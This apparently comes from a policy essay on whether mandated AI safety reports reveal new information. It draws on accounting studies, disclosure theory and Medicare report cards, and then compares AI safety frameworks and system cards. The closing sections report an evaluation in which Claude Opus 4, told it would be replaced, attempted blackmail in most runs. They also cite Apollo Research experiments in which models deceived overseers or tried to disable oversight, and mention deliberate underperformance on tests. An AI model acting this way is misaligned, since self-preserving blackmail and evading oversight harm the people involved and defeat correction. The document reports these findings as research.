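The last row of the table shows that prices kept drifting in the direction of the news for months after companies published it. Judging a report only by its first day can therefore miss some of the information it carries. If investors are slow to absorb a single earnings figure, specialists may be even slower to absorb a hundred-page safety report.

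### A busy week can still be a small part of the year

William Beaver, another accounting researcher, published a different test in 1968. A report can be good news for one company and bad news for another, so he measured the size of price changes regardless of their direction. He also measured how many shares changed hands. His sample covered 506 annual announcements by 143 companies between 1961 and 1965, according to the textbook chapter *Beaver (1968)*.

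*The First Half-Century of Empirical Capital Markets Research in Accounting in Pictures*, by Kothari, Schonberger and colleagues, reports that trading volume was about 30% higher than usual in the week of the announcement, and price variability was 67% higher. Volume is a useful second measure because investors can disagree about what a report means. If half become more optimistic and half more pessimistic, they will trade with one another and the price may hardly move, even though the report has changed everyone's mind.

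Beaver's result is compatible with Ball and Brown's because the announcement week can bring more news than an ordinary week while nearly all of the year's news still arrives in other weeks. A year has about 252 trading days, five of them in the announcement week. If price variance is 67% higher in that week and daily price changes are independent, the week accounts for (5 × 1.67) / (5 × 1.67 + 247), or 3.3%, of the year's total variance, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary week.

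Averages can also mislead. In 2000, Bamber, Christensen and Gaver reexamined the same period and found that most individual announcements had caused no unusual price reaction. The announcement week was the most variable of the 17 weeks around the announcement for only 10.8% of the companies in their analysis, compared with the 5.9% (1/17) expected by chance. They also objected to Beaver's sample, which left out companies whose financial year ended in December because he expected the reports of less closely followed companies to contain more news.

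A few surprising reports can account for most of the average effect. The same may well be true of safety reports. If nine in ten contain nothing unexpected and the tenth reveals a serious failure, the average won't describe any of them well.

More recent announcements have had larger effects. Kothari and colleagues repeated Beaver's test on quarterly announcements from 1973 to 2023. For companies with December year-ends, trading volume and price variability were about 100% above normal in the announcement week.

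### What share of a year's news arrives with earnings

Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *How much new information is there in earnings?*, measured how much of the information investors receive in a year comes from earnings announcements. Their method has the advantage that researchers don't need to guess what investors expected a company to earn.

American companies announce their earnings four times a year. For each announcement, the researcher records the share's return over three trading days: the day before, the day itself and the day after. A regression then tests how well the four short returns explain differences between companies in their returns for the whole year:

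annual return = a₀ + a₁ × window 1 + a₂ × window 2 + a₃ × window 3 + a₄ × window 4 + error

The relevant result is the regression's R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in annual returns that the four windows explain. If all news about companies arrived during those 12 days, R² would be 100%.

Even 12 days with no special news would explain something, because they are part of the year. If every trading day brought the same amount of news, they would explain 12/252, or 4.76%. Now suppose that the variance of returns on announcement days is *v* times that on the other 240 days, and that returns on different days are independent. R² would then be:

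12v / (12v + 240)

An R² of 11% would mean that variance on announcement days was about 2.5 times normal. An R² of 20% would mean five times.

Ball and Shivakumar reported an average of about 5% to 9% a year, or 1% to 2% for each announcement. They had already subtracted the 4.76% that chance would produce, so comparing their figures with 4.76% understates how much news earnings announcements carry. Shao, Stoumbos and Zhang (2019), in *The power of accounting information in explaining stock returns*, report that the figures before subtraction were about 10% to 14%. The 12 days around earnings announcements therefore explained at least twice as much as 12 ordinary days.

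Ball and Shivakumar called this a modest amount of new information. They inferred that reported earnings mainly serve other economic purposes, such as settling debt and pay contracts and disciplining managers' earlier statements. This fits the confirmation hypothesis. But a low R² is equally consistent with a report that nobody needs, so it cannot show by itself that the report disciplines anyone.

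### Is 11% a little or a lot?

In *How important are earnings announcements as an information source?*, Basu, Duong and colleagues (2013) obtained almost the same number but drew the opposite conclusion. Using data from 1972 to 2011, they found that the four earnings windows explained 11.08% of the variation in annual returns. They objected to comparing one source of information with all the others combined. They pointed out that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* had only about 3% and 6% of the American daily newspaper market, yet nobody would call either paper unimportant.

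They instead compared earnings announcements with randomly chosen windows and dividend announcements. Four random windows explained only 2.97%, below the theoretical 4.76% because news is concentrated on a few days. It took about 16 random windows to match four earnings announcements. Dividend announcements explained 7.25%.

Basu and colleagues also used hindsight to pick the day in each quarter when each company's share price moved most. The windows around those four days explained 10.76%, slightly less than the earnings windows. The biggest moves can explain less because a price jump that reverses a week later explains little of the return for the year. They concluded that no other single source of news matched earnings announcements, although the other sources together supplied much more.

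The results for legally required documents are particularly relevant to AI reporting. An American company usually announces its earnings in a press release and later files the legally required document, a much longer quarterly or annual report, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Filing days explained 5.81% of annual returns, about half as much as earnings days over the same years. Days when companies amended their filings explained 3.75%.

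Investors have usually seen the most important figures in a required filing before it appears. The law still deserves some credit for that earlier news because, according to the confirmation hypothesis, companies are more honest in their press releases when they know a filing will follow. The same would apply to an AI developer that describes its test results in a blog post shortly before publishing the required transparency report.

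Managers' own earnings forecasts look far more informative than scheduled announcements when the analysis covers only years in which a company issued at least one forecast. In those years, the forecast windows explained 20.87% of annual returns. But managers tend to issue forecasts when they have something surprising to say, and many companies issue none. When Basu and colleagues included the companies and quarters without forecasts, using random days in place of the missing forecasts, the figure fell to 5.70%. Comparisons between scheduled reports and reports triggered by events must likewise account for periods in which no event triggered a report.

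### Why the estimates differ

Shao and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and found that the earnings windows had become much more informative. They explained about 10% of annual returns from 1973 to 2003 and about 20% afterwards, apart from the years of the financial crisis. The studies' main results are easier to compare before anyone subtracts the share due to chance:

| Study | Days examined | Annual returns explained | Expected from ordinary days |
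|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Shivakumar | Earnings announcements, 1972–2006 | 10.7% | 4.8% in theory |
| Basu and colleagues | Earnings announcements, 1972–2011 | 11.1% | 3.0%, from random days |
| Basu and colleagues | Quarterly and annual filings, from 1994 | 5.8% | About 3% |
| Shao and colleagues | Earnings announcements, 1973–2003 | About 10% | 4.8% in theory |
| Shao and colleagues | Earnings announcements after 2003, outside the crisis | About 20% | 4.8% in theory |

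Most of the disagreement is about interpretation and period. For the years they share, the studies' measurements are very close.

The rise after 2003 evidently came from something investors learned at the same time as the earnings figure, not from the figure itself. Shao and colleagues found that changes in companies' annual earnings explained about 18% of the variation in returns in 1973 but only about 2% in recent years, partly because accounts now include more losses and one-time items.

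Between 2001 and 2016, companies increasingly published their own forecasts and more detailed accounts together with their earnings, and analysts increasingly updated their predictions at the same time. *Increased market response to earnings announcements in the 21st century* (Beaver, McNichols and Wang, 2020) finds that these additions explain a substantial part of the growth in investors' response to earnings announcements.

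Taylor and Tong (2021), in *How important are semi-annual earnings announcements?*, tried to separate the announcement from the commentary that follows it. They studied Australian companies, which report every half-year and must also disclose important news as it happens. When they measured returns over three trading hours instead of three days, the announcements explained less of the annual return, but still far more than such a short period would explain by chance. The announcements themselves therefore contained news, even though companies were already required to disclose important events immediately.

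Shao and colleagues prefer to explain the American increase differently, by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must have an auditor attest to the assessment. Shao and colleagues compared companies worth more than $75 million, roughly the threshold for compliance, with smaller ones. Earnings announcements became more informative in both groups, but more so among the larger companies.

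This evidence is only suggestive. Small companies also improved, so something other than that section had an effect, and large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides their legal duties. A related test of new rules for financial analysts found no statistically clear jump after 2003. Still, the result suggests that rules on how a company prepares and checks its reports can make readers respond more to those reports.

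The two explanations also rest on different measures. Beaver and colleagues measured how sharply prices moved and how much investors traded around the announcement. Shao and colleagues' R² excludes price movements that soon reverse and includes some of the slow adjustment afterward. Stricter rules and fuller announcements could both have contributed.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI safety reports. Investors anticipate earnings so well because analysts follow companies full time, managers publish forecasts, and quarterly reports come out before the annual one. Outside researchers have nothing comparable for models that an AI company uses only internally. Judging by the financial evidence, the part of a safety report that covers those models should therefore contain more news, provided the company describes them in enough detail.

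### Do required warnings about risk contain news?

Earnings are a number, while a safety report is mostly descriptions and judgments. Its closest financial equivalent is the "risk factors" section that the SEC has required in most companies' annual reports since 2005, which describes what could go badly wrong for the business. Critics expected lawyers to fill this section with warnings that would apply to almost any company.

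Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A company with heavy debts, for example, would write more about its financial risks.

This shows that the sections were broadly accurate, but investors may already have known which companies had heavy debts. Campbell and colleagues also found that the information in the risk sections was reflected in companies' share volatility, market value and how unequally informed their investors were. This is better evidence that the sections carried news, but it is indirect, because investors may also learn in other ways about the events that make a company's lawyers write more.

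*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with the wording of their earlier reports. Companies mostly repeat their old text, so a change often means that someone inside had a reason to make it. Companies that changed their wording substantially later did worse than those that did not. An investor who bought shares in companies that largely kept their wording and bet against those that changed it would have earned abnormal returns of up to 1.88% a month. Changes to the risk section were especially informative.

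Prices did not react noticeably when companies published the altered reports. Most investors seem to have missed the news for months, even though anyone could download the reports. A researcher who looked only at the days around publication would have concluded that the reports contained nothing new.

A change in a risk warning can be more informative than the warning itself, as an example using Bayes' rule and invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious problem controlling its models. Lawyers include a general warning about loss of control with probability 0.95 if the problem exists and 0.85 if it doesn't, since leaving it out is risky either way. Reading the warning raises the estimate from 30% to 32%. Now suppose the company changes the warning to say that such an incident "has occurred" instead of "could occur". If the probability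 of this change is 0.3 when the problem exists and 0.03 when it doesn't, the reader's estimate rises from 30% to 81%.

Safety reports would therefore be more useful if readers could easily compare each one with the last. SB 53's rule on changes to frameworks helps somewhat, but the law has no such rule for the wording of transparency reports, so readers have to compare those themselves. Companies also change their tests from one model to the next, so a new sentence may reflect a new test rather than a new danger.

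### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026, has 93 pages of risk factors. It was written for investors rather than safety specialists, but investors have a reason to read about any danger that might cost the company money.

The length alone is weak evidence of how much of the material was new. Campbell and colleagues' evidence suggests that a company with a long section faces many risks, which readers could have guessed about a frontier AI developer. American law also encourages length. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important, so a lawyer who is unsure about a warning will usually include it.

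The same liability makes specific statements of fact more believable. Buyers of shares in a large offering could claim far more in damages than the maximum penalty under SB 53. A reader might reasonably give more weight to a figure in a prospectus than to the same figure in a blog post, even if the company had already published it.

How much was new also depended on the reader. Private companies do not have to publish audited accounts, so outsiders usually learn a lot from the accounts in a first prospectus. A researcher who had read Anthropic's system cards and risk reports had already seen the company discuss misuse of its models and possible loss of control over them, but a pension fund manager may have been reading about these dangers, and how they could affect the business, for the first time.

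The usual tests work badly on a first prospectus. A company's shares do not yet trade on an exchange when it first offers them to the public, so there is no market price that could move when the prospectus appears. There is also no earlier edition to compare it with, as Cohen and colleagues did with annual reports. The nearest substitute is to check each specific safety claim against what Anthropic had published before October 26 and count only those missing from the earlier documents. Once a company is listed, its annual reports can be compared from one year to the next, which is more revealing.

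Investors could in principle have reacted by trading shares of listed companies that own part of Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, but the effect would be very hard to detect. If a stake in Anthropic made up 4% of a company's value, a disclosure that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would lower that company's share price by only 0.4%, less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

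### What share prices leave out

Even a perfectly measured price reaction would capture only part of what a safety report is for. A share price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, through damages, fines or lost customers. Suppose an accident would cost the public $20 billion, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion, and a report reveals that the yearly chance of the accident is one percentage point higher than investors thought. The expected harm to the public rises by $200 million a year, but the company's expected cost rises by only $10 million, or about 0.003% of the value of a $300 billion company.

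A company's share price may even rise on bad safety news. For example, a system card might show that a model finds software weaknesses better than any earlier model. That raises concern about cyberattacks, but investors may bid up the shares because they expect security companies to pay for the model.

A flat price is even harder to interpret. Investors may have already known everything in the report, or may not have noticed what was new, as in *Lazy Prices*. The report may also have contained offsetting good and bad news, such as a more capable model and a delay in its release. For ordinary company news, Ball and Brown estimated that about three-quarters of the value of the information that reached investors month by month was offset by other information within the year. Trading volume can help, since investors who disagree about mixed news may trade heavily without moving the price.

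Researchers could measure directly how a report changes the beliefs of people other than investors. They could ask biosecurity specialists or professional forecasters to estimate the probability that a particular claim is true before a report comes out, and again after reading it. A control group that had not read the report would show how much opinions had moved for other reasons. The sample would be small and some people would be reluctant to admit surprise, but the answers would concern the danger itself, whereas a share price reflects it only when shareholders stand to lose money.

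## Whether the information would come out without a mandate

Economists have an argument for expecting companies to publish their safety results even if no law requires it, but it depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet. The argument is that companies with good results want customers to see them, so customers grow suspicious of companies that publish nothing, and eventually nearly every company publishes. If that happened with AI safety, laws such as SB 53 would add very little information.

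### Why companies might publish anyway

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose an outside laboratory has scored the safeguards of five developers from 1 to 5, and no two developers have the same score. A developer may publish its score or keep it private, but cannot publish a false one. Customers pay more for better safeguards, and they know that every developer has a score.

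1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer is average and treat it as a 3. The developer with a 5 does better by publishing.
2. The four silent developers now average 2.5, so the one with a 4 publishes.
3. The remaining three average 2, so the one with a 3 publishes.
4. The last two average 1.5, so the one with a 2 publishes.
5. Only one developer is still silent, and customers can work out that its score is 1.

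Economists call this process unraveling. A law requiring publication would force only the worst developer to reveal its score, which customers would already have worked out.

### Where the argument fails

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if publishing is expensive. If companies' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing costs a company 0.1 on the same scale, companies below 0.2 stay silent. Readers value a silent company at 0.1, the average for that group, which is also what a company at exactly 0.2 would have left after paying to publish. If publishing cost 0.5 or more, no company would do it.

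In this case, readers know that a company that doesn't disclose has a low score, but they can't tell a score of 0.19 from one of 0.01. A mandate would add information only about the worst companies, which may be the ones a safety regulator most needs to tell apart.

AI developers have several reasons to withhold information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies don't disclose their computing power because they compete on it. Publishing a model's risks could also help people sue if the model later harms them.

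For all the information to come out without a mandate, readers must also know that a company has a result it could withhold. Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when they don't. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only half of companies know their own quality. The other half have nothing to publish and cannot prove it.

Informed companies will publish if their quality is above some cutoff, *t*, and stay silent otherwise. Silent companies are therefore a mixture. Half of all companies are silent because they are uninformed, and their average quality is 0.5. A further 0.5 × *t* are silent because they have a poor result, and their average quality is *t*/2. Readers' best estimate of a silent company's quality is:

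(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t)

A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. The equation simplifies to t² + 2t = 1, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed companies below 0.41 stay silent, and readers cannot tell them from uninformed companies.

The same calculation shows how much depends on what readers think the company knows:

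| Chance that a company is informed | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Outsiders assume that a large developer has tested how well its new model writes code, so they would take a missing result as a bad sign. They are much less sure whether it has measured how often the model deliberately does badly on tests. A developer can therefore leave out an awkward result on the second test, and readers may reasonably suppose that it never ran the test.

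Dye's model also suggests that a mandate should cover testing as well as publication. If a law requires companies to publish only results they already have, a company that expects bad news has a reason not to run the test.

The last weakness is that readers may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they judged correctly on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

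In the five-developer example, if customers always assumed that a silent developer scored 3, developers that scored 1 or 2 would gain by staying silent. Customers of a restaurant or a phone company soon discover such mistakes. Readers of AI safety reports get little feedback about catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are rare. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A required list of topics partly does this, because readers can see which topics a company skipped.

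### Medicare's report cards

How much people would have learned anyway is hard to measure, but Dafny and Dranove (2005) measured it for Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, in *Do Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?* Medicare members can join a private health maintenance organization (HMO), which offers more benefits at lower cost but restricts their choice of doctors. In November 1999 and November 2000, the government mailed 40 million people a handbook with quality scores for the HMOs in their area.

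People had other ways to find a good HMO, including friends, doctors and magazine rankings. Dafny and Dranove's enrollment figures for each plan and county from 1994 to 2002 showed members moving toward better plans well before the first report cards were mailed. They estimated this trend, assumed it would have continued, and counted only departures from it as the effect of the report cards.

The government had also collected three audited scores that it left out of the handbooks, such as the share of diabetic members who had an eye exam. Enrollment did not shift from its trend toward plans that did better on these unpublished scores. That makes it less likely that some other event helped good plans just as the handbooks arrived.

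Of the published scores tested, only the share of members who rated their own care as the best possible clearly changed people's choices. Its influence grew more in the year after the government published it than in the previous three years combined. The share of women who had received a mammogram, a more objective measure, made no clear difference.

Dafny and Dranove then used their estimates to simulate a county with one good HMO and one poor one, each starting with 2.74% of Medicare members in 1994. By 2002, ordinary learning had roughly doubled the good plan's share. The report cards moved members in the same direction, but their effect was 17% to 30% as large. In other simulated markets, it was 16% to 85% as large.

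Ordinary learning therefore had the larger effect, but it had eight years to work, while the simulations covered at most three years after the first mailing. By then few people were left in the poor plans to persuade. Which effect is larger also depends on the details of the model. NBER's *Do Medicare Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?* (2010) summarizes an earlier version of the study, in which report cards and ordinary learning had roughly equal effects.

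Some of the "ordinary" learning came from other report cards. The learning was nearly twice as fast in counties where the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* had rated a related plan from every insurer.

As Dafny and Dranove describe the study, Chernew, Gowrisankaran and Scanlon used Bayes' rule to model how report cards changed General Motors employees' opinions of their health plans. The scores had a statistically significant but small effect. Employees gave a lot of weight to what they already thought, possibly because they had already learned a good deal about the plans. If an employee's existing opinion carries as much weight as nine report cards, for example, a new report card closes only a tenth of the gap between her estimate and the published score.

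How a report card reached people may also have mattered:

| Group | How they got the ratings | Estimated share who switched plans because of them | Share of the group in HMOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare members | By mail | 3.1% | 12% |
| General Motors employees | From their employer | 3.9% | 40% |
| Retired federal employees and survivors | By looking for them, for example in a magazine | 0.7% | 12.5% |

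The Medicare mailing caused over four times as much switching, relative to the number of people in HMOs, as the ratings that federal retirees had to look up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods, but it suggests that a safety report on a company's website may inform far fewer people than could benefit from it.

Medicare members could at least judge their own doctors, but restaurant customers cannot see the kitchen, and they seem to have learned much less about hygiene without a mandate. Dafny and Dranove cite a study by Jin and Leslie, who found that restaurants with an "A" hygiene grade on display earned 5% more than those with a "B". In the two years before the grades appeared, hygiene scores had no detectable effect on revenue. People can try a released AI model, as they can a health plan, but a model that only the company's own staff use is more like the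 restaurant kitchen.

### What AI developers published before the laws applied

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 AI companies kept a promise to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one. Voluntary disclosure had therefore produced a good deal of information, but companies had also been able to break a public promise without legal consequence.

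Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates the frameworks. They scored each of the 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best available answer on every criterion would have scored 51%. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. At least one company had published each of those commitments, so most of the others could probably have said more.

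The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The ratings cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company scores badly if it leaves out good procedures and well if it describes procedures it never follows. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a score reflects what a company does. In Dye's terms, they do not know whether a gap in the document means the company has something to hide or has nothing to report.

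Developers were also inconsistent about publishing system cards. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The draft framework had included specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but xAI dropped them from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's scores on hacking tests exceeded the draft's limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

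A model card published late still reaches researchers and regulators eventually, but by then customers have had to decide whether to use the model. Even a mandate that set only the publication date would help customers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than catastrophic risk. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing, testing and customers. Wan and colleagues found that companies published much more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong:

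| Information | Companies that published it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Names of outside organizations hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Tests of the model's risks, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

This is roughly what we would expect from the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Capability results help sell a model, so companies publish them without a law. Risk results may frighten customers or attract lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four companies that reported risk tests at release, so a mandate to publish them may mostly require what those two already do. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the four.

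The index also shows little sign that companies compete to disclose more than each other, as unraveling requires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and know what to ask about them. IBM scored 95 out of 100, but it reported that its model cost about $10 million to build, so its secrets may be worth less to competitors than a frontier developer's.

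Several companies refused to take part. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Such excuses might be true, so outsiders can't assume that a company that stays silent is hiding bad news. This stops unraveling, in which companies disclose to avoid that assumption.

Even so, researchers can obtain a lot by asking. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, though no law required it. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they met a commitment to protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit part of the difference to the index. Some of what mandated reports contain might have come out through a well-run private ranking, as happened with *U.S. News* and health plans.

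But companies can stop answering. Fourteen submitted reports for the 2024 edition, and only seven did for 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023.

That fall overstates how much companies cut their disclosures. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, replaced 55, and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

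### The same developers after January 2026

For five large developers, it is possible to set ratings from before SB 53 took effect beside a review from the summer of 2026:

| Developer | SaferAI's score for its 2025 framework | Change in transparency index, 2024 to 2025 | Frameworks and commitments by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | −5 points | Fuller framework, some weaker commitments |
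| OpenAI | 33% | −14 | Fuller framework, some weaker commitments |
| Meta | 21% | −29 | Fuller framework, some weaker commitments |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | −6 (Google) | Fuller framework, some weaker commitments |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored in 2024 | Fuller framework |

The last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute gave no company a grade above C+ and accused four of the five of weakening earlier promises.

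A framework can easily become longer and weaker at the same time, because the topics required by law add text while the fines for breaking a framework encourage companies to promise less. The ratings fit this explanation but do not prove it, since competition could also have led companies to weaken their promises.

Anthropic's case shows that a required document can add little for a careful reader. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a new Frontier Compliance Framework, but Stelling and colleagues scored its older voluntary policy instead because that policy was more comprehensive. Google may have learned what to include from a regulator, since it added harmful manipulation to its framework, which Wan and colleagues point out matches one of the risks in the EU's code of practice.

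Legislators also limited how much new information the laws could add. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, finds that the more demanding bills failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. A law modeled on what leading companies already do will mostly either add information from companies that were doing less or keep the leaders from cutting back.

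European rules on training data are a rough test of a mandate in an area where companies had volunteered very little. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies gave no adequate answer to any of five basic questions about their data, such as its size and languages. EU law now requires a public summary of this data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 models still lacked one. The summaries mostly earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The mandate probably brought out many documents that would not otherwise exist, but most were too general to be much use.

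None of this measures the effect of SB 53. The ratings before and after January 2026 come from different organizations with different criteria, and a change in method can look like a change in behavior. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, after scoring half as much as DeepMind in October 2024. But SaferAI had judged all of a company's public documents in the earlier round and only its framework in the later one, which may explain part of Meta's gain.

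Companies also began to adapt before the deadline, as Anthropic did in December. Counting its new framework as part of the "before" period would hide an effect of the law. The large American developers came under SB 53 on the same day, while European deadlines were approaching and the developers' models were becoming more capable. No similar group of developers was unaffected by all of these pressures.

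Estimating the law's effect also requires knowing the trend before it. Suppose a developer's transparency score was 40 in 2025 and is still 40 in 2026. A simple comparison would suggest that the law had no effect. But if competition would otherwise have pushed the score down to 30, the law has preserved ten points of transparency. Dafny and Dranove could estimate such a trend from several years of figures for hundreds of counties. This is harder with the transparency index, which has had only three editions, with different questions in the latest.

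Its next edition could allow a better test by borrowing their idea of unpublished scores. Some of the questions overlap with SB 53, such as whether a developer reports risk tests at release, while others do not, such as how much energy and water the developer used in training. If developers became more open about risk tests but stayed just as secretive about energy, the law would be a more likely cause than a general change in attitude. For this comparison to work, the researchers would have to keep the wording of those questions the same.

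## What system cards have told outsiders

Large developers usually meet California's requirement for a transparency report by publishing a system card, and they decide most of what goes into it. In 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the safety information in Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, is more than 240 pages long. Length is a poor guide to how much outsiders learned, because they could have found out some of the contents in other ways.

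### Sorting one card's contents

A system card contains four kinds of material. The first is information that anyone with access to the model could test, such as its score on a coding exam. The second is information that only the developer could know, such as how the model behaved during training. The third is descriptions of the developer's procedures, and the fourth is text repeated from earlier cards.

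The table below sorts the Mythos Preview card by heading, placing each item in the class that best fits its subject. An item is a three-number heading, such as 2.3.4, or a two-number heading that the contents list does not divide further. There are 95 items, not counting 11 headings that only introduce or summarize other parts. A result counts as testable if someone with ordinary access to the finished model could run the same test or a close equivalent.

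| Class | Examples | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that anyone with access could test | Scores on coding and hacking tests; behavior in simulated conversations | 53 | 56% |
| Facts only the developer could know | Staff survey; behavior during training; studies of the model's internal workings | 21 | 22% |
| Descriptions of process | How Anthropic decided on the release; how it defines its risk thresholds | 17 | 18% |
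| Text carried over from earlier cards | Training data; crowd workers; usage policy | 4 | 4% |

The count is rough because a short passage on crowd workers counts as much as 12 pages of automated behavioral tests, and because several headings could go in either of the top two rows. Anthropic uses its own AI research tasks, for example, but outsiders could set similar ones. If ten such headings moved down a row, 43 would still be testable and 31 would cover facts only Anthropic could know.

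Who has access matters more than these borderline cases. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and almost nobody else could use it. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* on thezvi that no developer had initially withheld a model from the public entirely since GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. Without access, most readers could not check the 53 testable facts either, which brought the share of items they could not check to 78%. If Anthropic had sold the same model to the public, that share would have been 22%.

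The last row understates repetition, because familiar material also appears under other headings. Anthropic had described its automated biology tests in earlier cards and ran them unchanged, so only the scores were new. Some developers refer readers to an earlier card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as in two previous cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) opens with the same paragraph as the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

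Repetition can make changes easier for a careful reader to see, as it does in the risk sections of company accounts. Anthropic's cards have long included a set of AI research tasks. When a model failed them, Anthropic could argue that the model lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. Recent models, including Mythos Preview, pass nearly all of these tasks. Anthropic still publishes the scores, but acknowledges that they no longer show that a model is below the danger threshold.

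Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview is below the threshold now depends mainly on the judgment of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how they used the model. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgment is hard to show to outsiders. As models become too capable for the standard tests, a card may contain many scores that outsiders can check while its main conclusion rests on evidence that only the company has.

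### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

People may not know a fact even if they could have found it out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or try blackmail. Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

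The result made headlines around the world and evidently surprised many general readers. Safety researchers had more reason to expect something like it. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterward. In December 2024, the evaluator Apollo Research published experiments in which several models deceived their overseers or tried to disable oversight. Few researchers would have predicted 84%, but they already feared this kind of behavior.

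Outsiders could have run the blackmail test themselves on the day Opus 4 came out, because it needed only a written scenario and ordinary paid access. They could also have found the behavior cheaply in another model up to four months before the card appeared, but apparently nobody had published a test like it. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies on a similar scenario and published the results that June. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone had been able to download since January, attempted blackmail 79% of the time.

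The card's main contribution was therefore a good question that other researchers could then ask about any model. It revealed much less about Opus 4 in particular, since competing models behaved similarly. It also did not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where it would usually have other options.

### What outsiders inferred from the Mythos Preview card

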